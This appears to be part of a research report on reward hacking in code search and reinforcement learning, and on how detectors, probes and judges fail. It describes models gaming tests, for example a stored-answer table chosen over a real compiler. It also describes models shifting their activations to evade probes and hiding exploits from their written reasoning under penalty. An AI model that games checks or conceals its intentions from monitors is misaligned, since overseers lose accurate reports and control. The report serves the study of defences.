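Some searches stop as soon as a program passes the tests. Suppose a language model solves a task on 10% of attempts, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. In 100 attempts, about ten correct programs and 4.5 wrong ones pass, so an accepted program is correct 69% of the time. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that some program passes, but an accepted program is still correct 69% of the time. For a harder task that the model solves on 1% of attempts, an accepted program is correct 17% of the time.

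Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this with the models of the time in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. On two collections of short programming tasks, they accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked them against much larger hidden test sets. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

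Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. Models solve the easy tasks early, so the tasks that need many attempts are mostly hard ones, where correct programs are rare. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a related result for tasks on which one answer in N passes. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 9% of accepted answers are wrong when one in ten passes, about half when one in fifty does, and all of them when one in a hundred does. A program found after thousands of attempts is therefore more suspect than one that passed on the first try.

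Majority voting can also miss correct answers that the model has produced. In tests that Iyengar reports, a small Llama model found the correct answer at least once for 98% of the problems in a mathematics collection, but voting picked it for only about 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting returns the model's most common answer, so extra samples do not help where that answer is wrong.

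### What happened over 100 steps of search

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop study from the company Weco AI, measured how often gains in a search's score carried over to realistic use. The full study is an appendix to a later paper, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026).

Agents built on three leading models worked for 100 steps on each task, with three separate runs per set-up. For 43 GPU kernels, the agents could see only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The investigators then measured the overall speed of full training runs that used the kernels. For ten optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, the agents saw their scores on a limited set of cases, while the investigators used a larger hidden set. An optimisation counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden result.

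By this measure, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench were hacks. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the share with visible gains and the share with real gains widened from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100.

Exploits increase with more steps, as the selection formula predicts, but more slowly. Nobody removed hacks before selection, so m is 1. If 26.4% of tasks had been exploited after ten independent steps, the chance per step would be about 3%, and the formula would predict 95% after 100 steps. One likely reason for the slower increase is that tasks vary, so the agents exploit the vulnerable ones early and make slower progress on the rest. Later steps also build on earlier ones, so the steps are not independent.

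These percentages include more than exploits. Some kernels disabled the calculations needed for training or worked only for particular input sizes, but others may have been faster by themselves without speeding up the whole training run. On ALE-Bench, the measure mainly captures overfitting to the visible cases.

In some set-ups, the agents also reviewed their own history for signs of hacking. When a new best score triggered the review, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

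*SpecBench* extends the comparison to 30 larger programs, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combine them. Zhao and colleagues found that longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden pass rates, and the worst cases often became more severe. In one search for a C compiler, an early candidate was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead selected a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare, and more often features worked separately but failed when combined.

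Hacking can decrease as a search selects for higher grades. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that rewrote the software around AI agents and kept the versions with higher grades. The later agents hacked less on kernel tasks, even though those tasks were not part of the grade. The study could not identify which rewrites caused the improvement.

*CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports that SOL-ExecBench, a kernel benchmark, rejected 14.5% of its own agent's submissions as reward hacks. At that rate, an auditor that missed 2% of exploits would have a 95% chance of passing at least one in 1,000 candidates.

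### How often current models cheat

The latest models can have much lower cheating rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs AI agents through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists further tracker results of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

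If these rates carried over to program search, an auditor that missed 2% of exploits would face these risks:

| Model | Cheating rate | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.6% | 15% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 7.9% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 15% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

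A tenfold cut in p allows a search ten times as large at the same risk. GPT-6.2 Astra with 10,000 candidates has the same 80% risk as Gemini 4 Neon with 1,000. Choosing a model that rarely cheats can greatly reduce the risk in a small search, but the advantage disappears when the search is large enough.

The measured rates are also uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the tracker covers ordinary agent tasks, such as freeing space in shared storage, rather than program search. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a different benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, telling Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. A model that rarely cheats in a test it can recognise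 may therefore cheat more often in a real search.

The thoroughness of the audit also affects the measured rate. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of its logs for Cybench, a collection of security puzzles. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) individually audited 1,518 logs of 22 models on security tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. The two audits covered different models and counted cheating differently, so cheating that CAISI missed may not explain the whole gap. An explicit warning against cheating reduced the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased cheating in four models.

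A lower p helps less if the remaining exploits are harder to detect, because the risk depends on p multiplied by m. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the checks accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when stronger models wrote them. In the tests of Fable 5.2, peralice at first mistook some of the grader's correct alarms for false ones because the model had misreported the numbers its code used.

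Even a model that never cheated deliberately could produce exploits by accident, such as AlphaEvolve's irregular functions.

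## What happens when audit results are fed back into the search?

When an audit finds programs that exploit the reward, a designer can discard them or use the audit's verdicts to steer the search. Steering seems to make better use of a resource-intensive audit, but it changes what the search is optimising, so a detector that worked well on finished programs may stop working.

### Three uses of a verdict

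A designer can do three things with a program that a detector has flagged:

- Discard it at the end. The search runs without the detector, which only decides which finished programs to accept.
- Drop it during the search. The program does not become a parent, or does not count when training adjusts the language model.
- Penalise it. The program gets a lower score, which pushes the search away from programs like it.

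Discarding flagged programs at the end of the search does not affect which exploits it produces. Discarding or penalising them during the search makes the detector part of the reward, because a program whose exploit the detector misses keeps its full score and influences which programs the search generates next.

Suppose a search starts with two types of exploit. Type A makes up 95% of the exploits, and the detector catches 98% of them. Type B makes up the other 5%, and the detector catches only 20% of those. The detector therefore catches 94% of all exploits at first. If the search drops every flagged program, about two thirds of the surviving exploits are type B. If the next generation's exploits have the same mix as these survivors, the detector catches only 45% of them, and in the generation after that 21%. The detector has not changed, and random mutation would produce the same decline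 without any program recognising the detector or trying to deceive it.

A designer who reruns a whole search until its winner passes the audit also selects for exploits that the audit misses, though more slowly than when audit results are fed directly into the search.

### How large a penalty has to be

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied these effects in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 programming puzzles. The evaluator had a loophole that let the model's answer replace the tests. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code, so a successful exploit earned 3.5, the same as a correct solution. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 puzzles, and training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average for its puzzle.

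Simple arithmetic gives the penalty needed to make exploits unprofitable. Let s be the share of honest attempts that solve the puzzle, c the share of exploits the detector catches, and f the share of honest answers it wrongly flags. If each flagged answer loses 3w points, the average rewards are

exploit: 3.5 − 3wc

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3wf

The honest attempt earns more if

w(c − f) > 1 − s

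With s = 35%, c = 90%, f = 10% and w = 1, an exploit earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt 1.25, the figures Wong and colleagues give for a detector that is right 90% of the time. If the model solved only 20% of the puzzles, they would earn the same. The incentive to exploit is therefore strongest on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely succeed.

If the detector's catch rate fell to 50%, the penalty would have to rise to more than 1.6 times the reward for a correct answer. At a catch rate of 20%, it would have to exceed 6.5 times that reward. Once the detector flags exploits no more often than honest answers, no penalty is large enough. A larger penalty also takes more reward away from honest answers that the detector wrongly flags, and it increases the reward for any change that makes an exploit harder to detect.

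### What happened when a model trained against a detector

Wong and colleagues ran each setup ten times. They counted a run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if correct answers became less than half as common as before training. Without a detector, all ten runs were hacked.

They then penalised flagged answers, using either an LLM judge or a probe, a small network that reads the model's activations. In most runs, the model still exploited the loophole. The models trained against the judge were only slightly better at solving puzzles than before training, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse. Both did much worse than models trained without the loophole.

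To separate accuracy from robustness, the researchers also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real ones of the same or higher accuracy. A real detector's errors follow patterns that the search can learn, but when errors are random, no change to an exploit makes it more likely to pass.

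A detector that makes random errors offers less protection in an evolutionary search than in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning responds to the average reward of many similar answers, so an exploit that the detector catches nine times out of ten can lose points overall. An evolutionary search that stores its best program can keep an exploit that the detector misses just once.

In every run with a probe penalty, the model first shifted towards exploits that the probe already tended to miss. Later, its activations also changed, so that the probe scored exploits lower than it would have scored the same text before training. When the researchers dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them, the activations did not change in this way, but exploits that the probe missed still spread, as type B does in the example above. Dropping answers did not help when the judge did the flagging.

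Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the exploits. Stronger ones reduced them but tended to produce larger shifts in the activations. In the harshest set-up, which doubled the penalty's weight and added a deduction that rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost only wrong answers that the probe rated favourably.

These results are less encouraging than those of an earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*. That paper concluded that the best interventions matched the performance of a model trained without the loophole and did not significantly increase exploits. The project's first experiments had only three runs per method. Without any defence, the model exploited the loophole in 79% of its answers. A penalty based on a perfect detector cut this to about zero, and dropping the detected answers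 from the training data cut it to 0.9%. Even with perfect dropping, the model kept replacing the tests in answers that were otherwise correct. Those answers stayed in the training data, so the behaviour could become more common.

Across all the detectors in those first experiments, the exploit rate rose above 20% in one of the 15 runs that penalised flagged answers and in four of the 15 that dropped them. More accurate detectors left the model better at solving puzzles, but there was no significant link between accuracy and the exploit rate. With equally accurate detectors, dropping flagged answers kept task performance about two percentage points higher than penalising them.

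The small number of runs probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of results, but the detectors also differed. In the first experiments, the investigators trained the probe on examples of this exploit and described the exploit in the judge's instructions. The later probe was trained on general examples of deception, and the later judge was given no description of the exploit. Penalties seem to work much better when the designer already knows which exploit to expect, but a designer who knows this can often repair the evaluator instead, as the hacker-fixer loop does.

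### When the model stops mentioning its exploits

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they write explicitly that they are about to take a shortcut. This text helps auditors find exploits, and it is also an obvious target for penalties. According to Wong and colleagues, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalising exploits detected in a model's reasoning can fail to stop the exploits and can teach the model to hide its intentions.

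Google found a similar effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of words associated with exploits fell by 61% during the run, while features of the solutions associated with exploits became 26% more common. The share of exploits that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

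If those features track the number of exploits, then for every 100 exploits at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Despite the overall increase, an auditor who relied on the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would have seen a large one.

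The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of exploits stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation. But keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not always be enough. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues (2026) suggesting that penalising only a model's output can also make its reasoning less revealing.

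Another technique, inoculation prompting, permits exploits during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the training prompt told two Qwen models that they could overwrite the checking function. They did so nearly every time, but almost stopped once the investigators removed that sentence. The technique was less successful in the workshop paper's project, where some models continued to exploit the loophole in most of their answers. Inoculation can protect a model intended for other work later, but it helps much less in a program search, where the programs written during training may themselves be the product.

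### Where penalties worked

After their first results, Wong and colleagues looked for better ways to use a fallible detector. Even without a detector, replacing some hard puzzles with easier ones reduced the share of hacked runs from 100% to 60%. This fits the inequality above, since a higher success rate raises the expected reward of honest attempts.

A more capable judge also helped. Four judges had performed about equally well on a fixed test before training, so that test alone gave little basis for choosing between them, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy as training went on. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

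The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They made the detectors more sensitive, used easier problems, chose a stronger judge, and dropped answers the probe flagged instead of penalising them. In a medical task where the model could gain points by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both detectors reduced exploits to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task where the model could gain points by inventing facts, the judge cut the exploit rate by 86 percentage points, but the probe cut it by only 9. Before training, the probe had caught 68% of the invented facts in its own data set, but it caught only about 30% of the exploits that emerged during training.

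Wong and colleagues report that no method removed exploits completely without reducing performance. They used one small model and loopholes they built themselves, so a larger model or an unknown loophole could be harder to control.

### Retraining the detector as exploits change

If a detector fails because the search moves towards its blind spots, one remedy is to keep retraining it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do this before the real training begins. Their score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The method has two stages:

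1. A language model called the Hacker looks for answers that the reward model scores highly and a second network, the Auditor, accepts as genuine. The Auditor learns from the Hacker's exploits, including stored examples of older ones that it still misses. When the Auditor is catching most of the exploits, its training pauses until the Hacker finds new ones.
2. The designer freezes the Auditor and trains a fresh copy of the language model, multiplying each score by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine.

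For coding tasks, the investigators used the third power. A score of 10 with a confidence of 0.9 becomes 10 × 0.9³ = 7.3, while a score of 12 with a confidence of 0.2 becomes 12 × 0.2³ = 0.1. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training method | Exploit rate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% |
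| Reward adjusted by the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced exploits by about two thirds and slightly improved performance, despite wrongly flagging 5.6% of genuine answers and missing 5.2% of exploits. The final exploit rate was still nearly five times the rate before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues argue that a frozen Auditor is safe because the Hacker tested it harder than ordinary training would. That seems plausible for exploits the Hacker found, but less so for new ones. For example, an Auditor trained only on flattery reduced coding exploits from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on coding reduced them to 19.6%.

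*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared two ways of weakening the training signal from suspected exploits. Multiplying the score worked better than subtracting a fixed penalty because it mainly affected the high-scoring exploits that misdirect training. But if scores have no upper limit, a large enough exploit can still score highly after either adjustment. A false speed-up of 10,000 would still count as 80 after multiplication by 0.2³, more than most real speed-ups. The Auditor reads the internal activations of a learned reward model, and an evaluator that simply runs tests has none, so most program searches would need a different kind of detector.

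In a test closer to ordinary practice, Wong and colleagues let three runs exploit the loophole, trained a probe on the results, and repeated the runs with that probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs exploited it. The probe also suppressed exploits in seven runs that used the training data in a new order, but the activations in those runs shifted about as much as they had with the original probe. That shift is not visible in the low exploit rate, and it could matter if training went on for longer.

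### Keeping one detector out of training

A detector that shapes the search can no longer give a fair measure of how many exploits remain. A designer can keep a second detector out of training and use it only for measurement. Suppose this detector catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest programs. If it flags 13.5% of the final programs, the estimated share of exploits is

(0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 10%

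This estimate assumes that the second detector keeps its accuracy, which may not happen if it shares the first one's weaknesses. In three of their runs, Wong and colleagues found that the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, while three judges not used in training lost between 30% and 34%. If the second detector's catch rate had fallen by a third, from 90% to 60%, the same 13.5% would mean that about 15% of the programs were exploits.

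A different kind of evidence gives a better measurement than another LLM judge. In the puzzle experiments, the researchers could count exploits reliably because they ran the original tests where the model could not replace them. Written reasoning can also serve as independent evidence if the reward does not depend on it, and Google cites its accidental run as an example of why it does not penalise its models' reasoning.

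The designer must also not use the measurement to choose between designs. If a designer tries 20 versions of a penalty and keeps the one with the lowest measured exploit rate, the second detector has become part of the search. Some of the apparent improvement will then come from luck or from exploits that both detectors miss.

### Penalising programs that fail a sound check

A search can use a sound check without this loss of accuracy. Suppose a search for statistical models penalises every program that Karwowski and colleagues' type checker rejects. The language model will learn to write programs that pass, but every program that passes has probabilities that add up to one, so for likelihood hacking, c in the inequality above stays at 100% however long the search runs.

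The guarantee covers only programs that the check accepts. The evaluator must still reject the others rather than subtract a fixed penalty, because a program could inflate its own score by more than the penalty. The language model may keep proposing some programs that fail the check, but none of them can win.

Feeding audit results back into the search pushes it towards exploits that the check does not cover. In the statistical search, these include memorising the data and exploiting errors in the score estimate. In a search for verified code, the unchecked part is usually the specification or, as with AlphaVerus, the assumptions that a program may add to its proof. A long search might also find a bug in the checker itself, like the one in Lean's kernel.

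Penalties also make false rejections more harmful. When a type checker rejects an honest program, the search loses only that program, but a language model trained on the rejection becomes less likely to write anything similar. For example, if the restricted language has no built-in mixtures, the model may stop proposing them, even for data that a mixture would describe best.
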